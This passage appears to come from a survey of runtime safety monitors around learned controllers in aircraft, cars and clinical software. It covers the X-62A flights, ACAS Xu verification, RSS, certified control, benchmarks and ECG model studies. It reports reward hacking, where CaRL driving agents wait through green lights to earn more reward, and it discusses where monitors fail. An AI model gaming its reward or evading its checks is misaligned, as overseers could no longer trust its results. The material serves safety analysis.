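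Engineers could use limits from the 1990s with a 2020s neural network because the limits describe what the aircraft can withstand, not how its pilot makes decisions. The limits also made the network easier to change. Kohler reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across the 21 flights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said teams could update an agent and fly it again within hours. This supports the theoretical claim that engineers don't have to verify a monitor again each time they change the main controller.

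It is less clear how often the safety system had to act. Kohler says the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, and Aerospace America reports that neither of the two pilots on board had to take over in the September trials. The Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* reports that nobody on board touched the controls on a later flight against a simulated threat. These statements don't cover all 21 flights, and there seems to be no published count of automatic trips. Since a trip hands control to a pilot, the Aerospace America report suggests there were none in the September trials, unless officials counted only the times a pilot chose to take over.

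If the monitor never tripped, the dogfights are good evidence about the agents but weak evidence about the monitor, because it had no unsafe behavior to stop. The Air Force has not disclosed how often the agents won, so it is harder to judge how close to the limits they had to fly.

The conditions were also easier than combat. A participant quoted in ADBR, an Australian defence publication, said live flights showed "some differences" from simulation. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. Other flights have used live infrared data, and DefenseScoop reports 27 autonomous interceptions of aircraft in eight flights.

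### Neural controllers inside filters

The Guardrails flights tested a gradual monitor with a human pilot, and the dogfights tested neural networks with a switching monitor. Researchers have combined a neural network with a filter mainly in simulation and on small drones. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a filter based on a simple aircraft model and tested it around a neural controller in a more detailed simulation of the X-62A based on flight data.

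Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, used drones in a caged laboratory to imitate one spacecraft inspecting another. The neural networks controlling the craft had learned to inspect as many points as possible while saving fuel, without any safety limits in training. In one run, the safety filter often slowed the simulated craft, so it used less fuel but missed some of the points.

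To test the filter itself, the researchers replaced the network with a conventional controller that steered straight at the other spacecraft. The filter was supposed to keep the two crafts' centres at least 10 metres apart, the distance at which they would touch. When it used simulated positions, it kept the simulated craft outside that distance, but the real drone strayed inside. When it used measurements from the real drone, both the simulated craft and the drone crossed the boundary, but the filter held the craft near it instead of letting it continue to the other spacecraft's centre.

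In two further runs with real measurements, one with the filter and one without, a drone controlled by a neural network drifted towards the laboratory wall. A separate monitor designed for the drones prevented a crash. The spacecraft filter could not have done this because its rules concerned the other spacecraft and did not cover walls. Dunlap and colleagues call the system robust to disturbances but recommend a filter that allows for measurement errors.

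In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues looked for such problems before a flight. They imagined a test in which a neural network steers an aircraft into formation behind a crewed one. A filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft in its permitted airspace, the test aircraft's safety trips enforce limits on quantities such as speed and g-force, and a safety pilot watches everything.

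For each signal between these parts, the researchers asked what would happen if it were wrong, missing, early or late. For example, if the lead aircraft's reported position is wrong, both the network and the filter may act on it. The safety trips would not necessarily activate, because an aircraft can have a normal speed and g-force right up to a collision. If they don't, the remaining safeguard is the safety pilot, who should be able to see the other aircraft.

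### Collision avoidance from rules to neural networks

Airliners already carry a collision monitor, TCAS II, which issues instructions to climb or descend but leaves the flying to the pilots, who can overrule it. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb.

Experts wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand. A central rule estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed, then compares the result with a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds. For two aircraft four nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots, the estimate is 24 seconds. Many other rules handle cases where this estimate is misleading, such as when two aircraft close very slowly.

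ACAS X, the designated successor to TCAS, replaces most of TCAS's rules with a table. Engineers write a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assign a penalty to each bad outcome, with a very high penalty for a near collision and lower ones for unnecessary alerts or reversed instructions. A computer works backwards from possible outcomes to calculate the expected penalty of each instruction in each situation, then stores the results. In flight, the system looks up the instruction with the lowest expected penalty. Experts still set the goals but don't write a rule for each situation. Singletary and colleagues still describe TCAS as the most common system of this kind.

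Developers test both systems on large numbers of simulated encounters generated from statistics of real radar tracks. They run each encounter with and without the system and count near collisions, usually defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If 1,000 encounters end in a near collision without the system and 50 do with it, the risk ratio is 5%. Some of those 50 encounters may have been safe without the system, so developers count these separately. The ratio is useful for comparing designs, but it depends on the encounter statistics, and random simulations may miss rare dangerous encounters.

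In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used mathematical proof to look for those rare cases. They assumed the other aircraft keeps a steady course and the pilot follows the instruction as expected, then proved which starting positions are safe for each instruction. When they compared the results with a development version of ACAS X, they found instructions that could lead to a near collision. Some of these cases may be harmless in practice, because the system can issue a stronger instruction a few seconds later. Developers could still use the proof to find specific situations to examine that average simulation results would not have shown.

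ACAS Xu, the version for drones, needs tables of about two gigabytes, which is a lot for aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the tables, and together the networks take up less than three megabytes. They are harder to inspect than the tables, because nobody can look up what a network will do across a range of situations.

Guy Katz and colleagues built a program called Reluplex in 2017 to answer such questions by proof. Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. Once each unit is fixed to one of these two cases, the rest is linear arithmetic. Checking all 2³⁰⁰ combinations would be impossible, so Reluplex rules out large groups of them and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. For example, it checked whether a network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and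 approaching from the left. Reluplex proved several such properties for whole ranges of inputs and found inputs that violated others.

These proofs show that a small learned component with a narrow job need not be a black box. They cover only the properties that someone wrote down, and modern language models are many millions of times larger than these components.

### False alarms

People may switch off a monitor that annoys them. In a study during the development of Auto GCAS, the system that rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead to the system being switched off. Its designers therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions.

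To decide what counts as interference, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded that an automatic pull-up would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The 2016 aircraft was falling at over 900 feet per second on average, so it fell about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off.

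False alarms also make up a larger share of alarms as controllers improve, just as an answer checker's rejections become less reliable with a better model. If a monitor gives one false alarm every 10,000 flight hours and the controller causes a real danger every 100,000, about 91% of alarms are false. If the controller is ten times safer, 99% are false, so pilots have less reason to trust any given alarm.

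### Bad data and nowhere safe to go

A monitor that acts on a faulty measurement can cause the accident it is supposed to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a navigation failure might make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The system therefore checks the equipment it depends on and does not intervene if any of it has failed. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the aircraft without the system's protection while the fault lasts.

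The formation flight analysis requires both aircraft to check that position reports are reasonable and complete. These checks would catch a report that puts the lead aircraft 100 miles away, but perhaps not one that is wrong by 200 feet. An independent measurement of the distance between the aircraft would help more than another rule applied to the same report.

Monitors also need somewhere safe to take the aircraft. An aeroplane can't stop in flight the way a car often can on the road, so designers use manoeuvres such as flying in a circle, which take up space. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second in a level turn with a 60-degree bank has a turning radius of about 2.4 kilometres. If it is flying straight at a no-fly boundary, it must start turning at least that far away, and earlier to allow time to roll.

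If someone activates the monitor closer than that, the guarantee does not apply, because the aircraft did not start in a safe state. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues therefore call for a check on the starting position before the system takes control. If the filter later fails to find a safe command, it must report an error, and the switch gives control to the safety pilot. This fallback is reasonable for a test flight, but an aircraft with nobody on board would need a different one.

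### What a few supervised flights can prove

Flight tests can show that a monitor works on a real aircraft, with its delays, vibration and imperfect measurements. They can also reveal mistakes in the model, as the small g-force violations did. But they cannot show that failures are rare. Even if all 21 X-62A flights had passed without a pilot taking over, the true rate of takeovers could be as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence. Showing by testing alone that a monitor meets commercial aviation's billion-hour standard would take about three billion hours without a failure.

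Safety pilots, restricted airspace and planned manoeuvres made the X-62A flights acceptably safe, so the flights' success does not show how the monitor and the neural network would perform alone. An aircraft in normal service would not have all of these protections.

Engineers can learn more from each flight by forcing the monitor to act. The formation flight plan includes tests in which a scripted controller replaces the network, so the team can choose when to challenge the filter. The Guardrails pilot did much the same by hand. In tests with a neural network, engineers could add deliberate faults, such as delayed position reports, and record every intervention and whether it was necessary. Readers would learn more about a monitor from published counts of false alarms and missed dangers than from a statement that nobody had to take over.

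## Safety rules around learned driving systems

A car's safety depends less on fixed limits, like those that protected the X-62A, than on what nearby drivers, cyclists and pedestrians do next. The car also has to detect these people with its own sensors, usually with the help of neural networks. A safety monitor therefore needs assumptions about how people will behave and information about where they are, and either can be wrong.

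### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of written driving rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it as a mathematical model of safe driving that people can inspect. One of its rules gives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction in the same lane:

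d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here *vᵣ* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to *a*, and it then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

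If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres, or about 1.5 seconds of travel. This is less than the 50 metres in the earlier stopping example, mainly because the car ahead also moves forward while braking.

Engineers have to choose B, the hardest braking they assume from the front car, although they don't control that car. If they set B to 5 m/s², the required gap shrinks to 14.35 metres, and the rear car can hit a front car that brakes at 8 m/s². If they assume the front car could stop instantly, the gap grows to 54.35 metres, and other drivers would probably keep pulling into it. The choice is partly a judgement about how people may reasonably drive. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving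 as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

The rule is exact once engineers have chosen the numbers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a machine-checked proof that the same-lane rule prevents collisions within its model of how cars move. The broader RSS promise of no accidents holds only if every car follows the rules. The formula also assumes that the gap and both speeds are known, but a real car has to measure them.

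### Why a simple road monitor falls short

In a Simplex system, the monitor usually relies on the perception software to interpret the surroundings. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue that this is a poor fit for cars, where perception is more complicated and error-prone than control. Engineers cannot easily verify the perception software either, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

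An obvious remedy is to give the monitor a simpler perception system of its own. The researchers, most of them at MIT, concluded that this would not work, because a road monitor needs three properties that conflict:

- It must be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively.
- It must be honest, meaning that it intervenes only when the proposed action is a safety risk.
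- It must be sound, meaning that it keeps the car safe across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

A monitor needs good perception to be both sound, meaning it prevents every unsafe action, and honest, meaning it intervenes only when necessary. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a monitor can be sound by never letting the car move or honest by never intervening. Suppose a monitor brakes when at least 10% of its laser readings come from something close. It can miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer readings than that, but with a much lower threshold it will brake for snowflakes. Software that can tell motorcycles from snowflakes is probably too complex to verify.

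Each existing system lacks one of the properties. Automatic emergency braking may act too late to prevent a collision, so it is not sound. RSS can be honest and sound, but it relies on the car's full perception system, so engineers cannot verify the whole check. The argument is informal, and better sensors could weaken it by making snow easier to recognise.

### Making the driving system supply the evidence

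Chow and colleagues propose requiring the main driving system to show the monitor why an action is safe. The driving system assembles a certificate containing the proposed action, selected sensor readings and, where needed, an interpretation of them. The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the driving system can choose which readings to submit but can't alter them. The monitor then checks the certificate against fixed rules. It can be much simpler than the driving system, which may need complex learned software to find good evidence.

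The first version uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A reading from beyond the car's stopping distance shows that the line to that point is clear. The driving system discards the readings it attributes to snow and submits the rest to the monitor as a certificate. The monitor checks that these readings cover the lane without wide gaps. If the driving system mistakes a fallen branch for snow and discards the branch's readings, it leaves a gap, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

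The researchers tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted a clear path through the confetti and rejected certificates that left out the cables. It had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller. But one setting allowed gaps of up to 90 centimetres between readings at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. With gaps that wide, the monitor can rule out a car in the lane, but not a motorcycle. A stricter setting would need more readings and take longer to check.

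Lane markings are harder to certify than physical obstacles because they are a social convention. The monitor checked that the proposed lane lines were parallel, the right distance apart and in the same place as markings in the camera image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it caught several mistakes, which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. It also rejected proposed lines where the markings were badly faded or hidden behind queueing cars. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 3.6 metres.

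Sunlight reflected along a concrete barrier can also look like a lane line. A third version of the certificate used lidar to check that the lines lay on the ground, and the monitor correctly rejected a strip of tape on a raised platform. But the monitor relied on the driving system for the ground's position, so an error in that position could still go undetected.

These results are individual cases, so they don't show how often the monitor would stop a real car unnecessarily. A clear lane can also fill up a moment later, for instance when a car pulls out of a side road. Chow and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules for crossing traffic, which would again require assumptions about other drivers.

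### A separate computer for the supervisor

In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Munich describe a supervisor that runs on its own processor, so it can keep working if the main computer crashes or slows down. It treats the planner, which may be learned, as a black box and checks whether the car could physically follow each planned trajectory. For example, it rejects a path that curves more sharply than the steering allows.

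The supervisor also reports a fault if too much time passes without a new trajectory, because a planner whose trajectories are all safe can still react too late if it produces them too rarely.

Checks on the supervisor's processor took between 1.09 and 1.20 milliseconds. A faster general-purpose computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds but took up to 1.53. The slower processor is better for this job because engineers can predict its worst case.

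The prototype is far from ready to protect a car. Moller and colleagues tested it on prerecorded trajectories, and it did not yet check for collisions or have a fallback controller. When they inserted delays, it logged warnings but took no action. The design also relies on the main software for the positions of other road users, so any errors in those positions carry over into its checks.

### Rules about things the car cannot measure

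Safety rules often refer to exact quantities, such as the true distance to another car, that are available in a simulator but that a real car can only estimate. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) looked for substitute rules that use only what the car can observe. In one case, a simulated car used a camera to follow another car and had to keep its distance within a fixed range. The researchers used the true distance to label 2,000 runs as safe or unsafe, and a program then searched for rules about the camera images that predicted a violation 100 simulation steps ahead.

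On 400 new runs, the resulting monitors caught an average of 53 of the 69 unsafe ones, and about 95% of their alarms were correct. One rule required the image to contain fewer than 38 black pixels after an initial period. An engineer can read this rule and see why it works in a simulation where the lead car is black and dark objects confuse the camera system, but it would be useless on a real road. Although the rule looks like a written check, a program learned it from data, so it needs the same testing under new conditions as any other learned component.

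A monitor can also miss faults that its rules don't cover, even when it measures everything those rules require. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands, such as commands to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. Three monitors that checked only local driving safety, such as collisions and road edges, detected none of these faults in 108 runs each. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its trip had a detection rate of 59% and raised the share of successful trips from 44% to 73%.

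### What companies say about their systems

Waymo's driverless taxis use a learned model to propose trajectories and a separate onboard layer to check them, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* called this layer "a separate, AI-based safety system". The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning.

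Waymo's safety layer can therefore be separate from the driving model without being hand-written. People may have written the limits, but a learned component seems to help decide whether a trajectory meets them. This component could make the layer better at recognising real danger, but it also makes it harder to verify, as Chow and colleagues would predict.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is of the main driving model. According to Waymo's earlier post, that model produces signals for validating trajectories. If the layer depends on these signals, the model and the layer could both miss the same pedestrian. Neither post reports how often the layer intervenes or how often it does so unnecessarily.

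Tesla and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, argue for end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying separate components were easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. Both companies expect simple designs trained at large scale to win, as Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* would suggest.

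Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

The designs may differ less than the companies suggest. Waymo also trains its main model end to end, although the model has several parts. A diagram of Wayve's system includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI found no details of how it works.

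Some systems put hand-written rules around a learned driver. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) cites two from published research, SafetyNet and InterFuser. A reader's comment under the Understanding AI article describes a third, openpilot, in which a separate safety processor checks the messages between the learned system and the car. The comment is not from openpilot's developers, so it is weak evidence of how well the arrangement works.

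### Why crash rates don't measure the monitor

Waymo claims that its cars have fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That figure describes the whole service, including its sensors, maps, learned driver and choice of roads, so even if independent data confirm it, it doesn't show how many crashes the validation layer prevented.

Waymo could estimate how often the safety layer is right to reject a trajectory by simulating what would have happened if the car had followed it. A rejection is correct if the trajectory would have caused a crash, and false otherwise. Crashes on trajectories that the layer accepted would need separate study, because another driver may have caused them. The estimate would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behaved.

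Deaths are too rare to show soon whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. Chow and colleagues cite a calculation that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate of about one per 100 million miles.

### Rule-based planners on nuPlan

Benchmarks compare written rules and learned systems directly, but they test the rules as drivers, not as monitors. The nuPlan benchmark uses 1,300 hours of recorded driving to create 15-second simulations. Planners receive the exact positions of other road users, so perception errors don't affect the results. Each run earns a score out of 100 for progress, comfort, obeying the speed limit and keeping clear of other vehicles, and usually scores zero if the car causes a collision.

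*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduces a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. It combines five target speeds with three sideways positions in the lane, simulates the resulting 15 trajectories and picks the one with the highest score. If that trajectory still leads to a collision within two seconds in simulation, the planner brakes hard.

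The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 93 when other cars repeated their recorded movements and 92 when they reacted to the planner. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72. The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula over 20 years old that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, also beat the learned planner, with scores of 76 and 77. A hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge by using PDM-Closed's rules for immediate driving and a learned model for longer-range predictions.

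The nuPlan benchmark favoured rule-based planners in two ways. PDM-Closed chooses its trajectory with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's scoring formula. The simulated cars that react to the planner follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) acknowledges may give an unfair advantage to planners based on the same model. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) made the reacting traffic more realistic, the rule-based planners' scores fell and the learned planners' scores rose.

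Learned planners have since nearly caught up with rule-based ones on the original benchmark. The table shows the scores that Look collected, along with the score of its own best rule-based planner on this benchmark.

| Planner | Type | Recorded traffic | Reacting traffic | Hard scenarios, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's lattice planner | Rules | 90.0 | 90.4 | 79.3 |
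| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | Not given |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned and rules | 94.3 | 92.9 | 82.0 |

A planner that combines learning with rules has the highest scores in the table. The hard scenarios are biased against PDM-Closed, because researchers chose them for being difficult for that planner. The table also leaves out some newer work, such as *RAD-LAD* (2026), which reports that a planner called RAD significantly outperforms PDM-Closed.

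### Written rules with learned perception

Look also tested whether hand-written planners still work when they depend on learned perception. UniAD is an end-to-end driving model with separate outputs for perception and planning. Look kept UniAD's perception, replaced its planner with each of 16 textbook methods in turn, and tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images. Nine of them scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100.

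UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment couldn't show whether perception or planning was to blame.

The textbook planner did much better with standing and oncoming cars, but no better with cars that steered towards it. Its rules compared its path with UniAD's forecasts of where other cars would go, and those forecasts did not include the turn. All these results come from one end-to-end model, so stronger learned planners might leave less room for improvement.

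### Training on the driving score

The formula that PDM-Closed used to choose trajectories has gone on to judge learned planners. As *DriveFuture* (2026) explains, the NAVSIM benchmark adopted that style of scoring. NAVSIM tests systems that plan from camera images and other sensor data. *S2Planner* (2026) gives the formula for its first version:

score = NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, EP how much progress it makes, TTC whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision, and C how comfortable the ride is. If either NC or DAC is zero, the whole score is zero.

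*TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports that human drivers score 94.8 on this version, while PDM-Closed, which uses exact information about its surroundings, scores 89.1. The humans have perfect averages for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, and 99.9 for comfort. Nearly all of the 5.2 points they lose are for progress, where they average 87.5. *FlowR2A* (2026) explains that progress on this benchmark is measured against a trajectory from PDM-Closed.

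A planner could therefore beat the human score by driving farther, without being any safer. The test lasts four seconds and other cars repeat their recorded movements, so the score can't show whether the planner would have forced another driver to brake. NAVSIM's second version adds measures such as traffic-light compliance and lane keeping, and repeats the test after changing the car's starting state.

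These gaps matter more when the score is also the training reward, as it is for ReCogDrive and NoRD, two driving models discussed in *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026). A rise in the score after such training could come from better driving or from faster progress that the human drivers had reason to avoid. To tell them apart, researchers would need a held-out test in which other cars react to the model's car.

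*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of reward hacking with an older hand-written reward. Cars earned reward at every moment for driving at the right speed, which is zero at a red light. The simulator's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some cars learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward for standing still at the next red. Many later stopped doing this, but still drove unusually slowly towards green lights.

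The researchers replaced the old reward, which the driving system could gain by waiting, with one for completing more of the route. Offences such as speeding reduced the new reward, and a collision ended the run. Since a route has a fixed length, waiting no longer added to the reward. With the usual amount of data per training update, systems trained with the new reward scored 21 points on a driving test, against 34 with the old one. With four times as much data per update, the score with the new reward rose to 38, while the score with the old reward fell to 2.

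After much longer training, the CaRL planner scored 64. A rule-based planner scored 73 on the same test, but it had advance information about which dangerous situations would appear and special rules for handling them. Jaeger and colleagues consider such rules unrealistic for the full range of situations on real roads.

They also designed their reward so that the behaviour that maximises it would also maximise the benchmark's score. This prevents the car from getting a higher reward by doing worse on the benchmark, but it doesn't make up for what the benchmark leaves out. HUGSIM's score, for example, ignores driving direction, so training on it wouldn't discourage a car from driving in an empty oncoming lane.

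## Clinical studies of expert rules and learned diagnosis

Clinical rules, like driving rules, can either make decisions or check someone else's. A diagnostic rule identifies what is wrong with a patient, such as whether a heart tracing shows a heart attack. A prescribing rule warns about a dangerous order, such as one for a drug that the patient is allergic to. Several studies have compared learned models with a diagnostic rule on the same patients, but there is much less evidence on how well prescribing rules work.

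### The written criteria for a heart attack

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from 12 viewpoints, called leads. The ST segment is the fairly flat stretch of the tracing after the main spike of each heartbeat. A blocked coronary artery can raise this segment, so doctors use its height to decide who needs an emergency procedure to reopen an artery.

The usual criteria require the ST segment to be newly raised by at least 1 mm in two neighbouring leads. The thresholds are higher in chest leads V2 and V3: 1.5 mm for women, 2 mm for men aged 40 or over and 2.5 mm for younger men. A rise of 2.2 mm in both of these leads would therefore meet the criteria in a man of 40 but not in a man of 39.

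In *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model* (2023), Herman, Meyers and colleagues cite findings that 25–30% of patients whose heart attacks do not meet the ST-elevation criteria have a blocked artery, which doctors discover only on a delayed angiogram (an X-ray of the arteries). Conversely, in 15–25% of emergency call-outs for a suspected ST-elevation heart attack, doctors find either no blockage responsible or another cause.

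### Learned models against the criteria

Herman and colleagues trained a neural network on 18,616 ECGs and tested it on 2,222 patients with suspected heart attacks from one Belgian and two US centres. About a fifth of the patients had a blocked or badly narrowed artery that needed emergency treatment. The model's sensitivity, or recall, was 80.6%, compared with 32.5% for the written criteria. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it cleared, was 93.7%, compared with 97.7% for the criteria. The model found about 235 more of these arteries than the criteria did and raised about 70 more false alarms.

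Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, tested the same model, now named Queen of Hearts, on 24,511 people who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. Of these, 467 (1.9%) had a heart attack caused by a blocked artery. The researchers also tested an extended set of written criteria, with extra lead combinations and special rules for patients with other heart conditions that distort the ST segment.

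| Test | Blocked arteries found, of 467 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Written ST-elevation criteria | 107 (23%) | 504 |
| Extended written criteria | About 190 (41%) | About 1,200 |
| Learned model | 243 (52%) | 237 |

The extra rules found more blocked arteries but more than doubled the false alarms, while the learned model did better on both counts. Keeping the original criteria as a second alarm alongside the model would also make little sense. The model missed only seven of the cases the criteria found, so raising an alarm when either test was positive would catch seven more patients but add 455 false alarms.

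Both tests had lower sensitivity in Sweden than in the earlier study, probably because ambulance crews had already taken many patients with obvious ST elevation straight to the heart unit. This left mainly patients who had not already been identified by the criteria, so the criteria's sensitivity among all heart attack patients would be higher than 23%. The study also applied the criteria to automatic measurements, which tend to be smaller than manual ones.

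A model that is good at detecting heart attacks can still be unsafe for cancelling emergency call-outs. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* covers 2,523 US patients for whom doctors had called out the emergency team. The model cleared 106 of the 133 patients who had no heart attack, but it also cleared about 129 of the 2,076 who had a heart attack with a culprit artery. If it had cancelled the call-outs for the patients it cleared, it would have stopped more necessary procedures than unnecessary ones in these two groups.

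Another group, led by Al-Zaiti, trained a model on ambulance ECGs from 4,026 patients. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* reports its AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than one without it (0.5 is no better than guessing). The AUC fell from 0.91 on held-out patients to 0.87 at two outside sites, but was still higher than that of clinicians (0.80) and commercial software (0.75).

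### How independent the reference standard was

Angiography shows the artery itself, so in principle researchers can use it to test both the criteria and the model. But doctors use the ECG to decide who has an angiogram, and only 62% of the patients in the study by Herman and colleagues had one. If an artery was narrowed but blood still flowed through it, the case counted as positive only if doctors had treated it urgently. ST elevation makes urgent treatment more likely, so this definition may have favoured the written criteria.

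In the Swedish study, reviewers classified nearly all patients without seeing their ECGs and before anyone applied the tests. The exceptions were 22 patients who died within three days without an angiogram. Reviewers used the ECGs for these patients and classified 15 as having a blocked artery.

The studies are not fully independent of the model's developer, Powerful Medical. Several researchers in the first study worked for the company, and three in the Swedish study own shares in it, although the company did not help classify the patients. In the first study, the model performed about as well as two ECG experts, but those experts had labelled some of the ECGs used to train it.

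Timing is another problem, because an artery that is blocked during the ECG may reopen before the angiogram. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Electrocardiogram Detecting Culprit Vessel Blood Flow Abnormality* describes a plan to avoid this by recording ECGs during angiography in more than 700 patients at nine European centres.

### Two weeks of heartbeats

Portable ECG recorders produce far more data than doctors can read, so technicians usually review the recordings and pass on the important episodes. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, tested whether a learned model could do this instead. They used recordings from 14,606 patients, lasting 14 days on average, which 167 technicians had already analysed using an older program that matched heartbeat shapes to templates.

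The model's average sensitivity for critical rhythm problems was 98.6%, compared with 80.3% for the technicians. It missed a critical diagnosis in about 3 of every 1,000 patients, while the technicians missed one in about 44 of every 1,000. The model also raised more false alarms, roughly one in every 6 recordings compared with one in every 14. For ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 27% of the model's alarms were correct, compared with 68% of the technicians'.

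Panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, set the reference standard by labelling 5,235 short extracts without knowing what the model or the technicians had reported. The model had already marked where each heartbeat was, but the panels could correct these marks. The panels saw an arrhythmia only if the model or the technicians had flagged it, so arrhythmias that both missed were not counted, and the sensitivity estimates for both are probably too high.

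The study compares a learned model with people using older software, so it does not isolate the effect of written rules. Written definitions still determined what the model had to find. For example, a pause in the heartbeat counted as critical if it lasted at least 3.5 seconds.

### How a prescribing system checks an order

*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* reports that 70% of the medication errors that harm patients in acute care occur at the prescribing stage. Prescribing software checks for these errors using stored rules. It compares the dose with a permitted range, which may depend on the patient's age, weight or kidney function, and the drug with the patient's recorded allergies. The allergy checks group related drugs, so an order for amoxicillin triggers an alert for a patient with a penicillin allergy.

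The software checks for interactions by looking up each pair of drugs in a table of dangerous combinations. A patient taking ten drugs has 45 pairs, and an eleventh drug adds ten more. These lookups are exact, but they can only use what is in the patient's record. If nobody has recorded a patient's penicillin allergy, an order for amoxicillin goes through without a warning.

Incorrect records can also cause false alarms. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, studied 342,338 alerts at two Boston hospitals. Of the recorded allergic reactions to opioids, 38.2% were side effects such as an upset stomach rather than immune reactions. The share of alerts that staff overrode had risen to 89.7% by 2013.

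### Overrides, missed errors and harm

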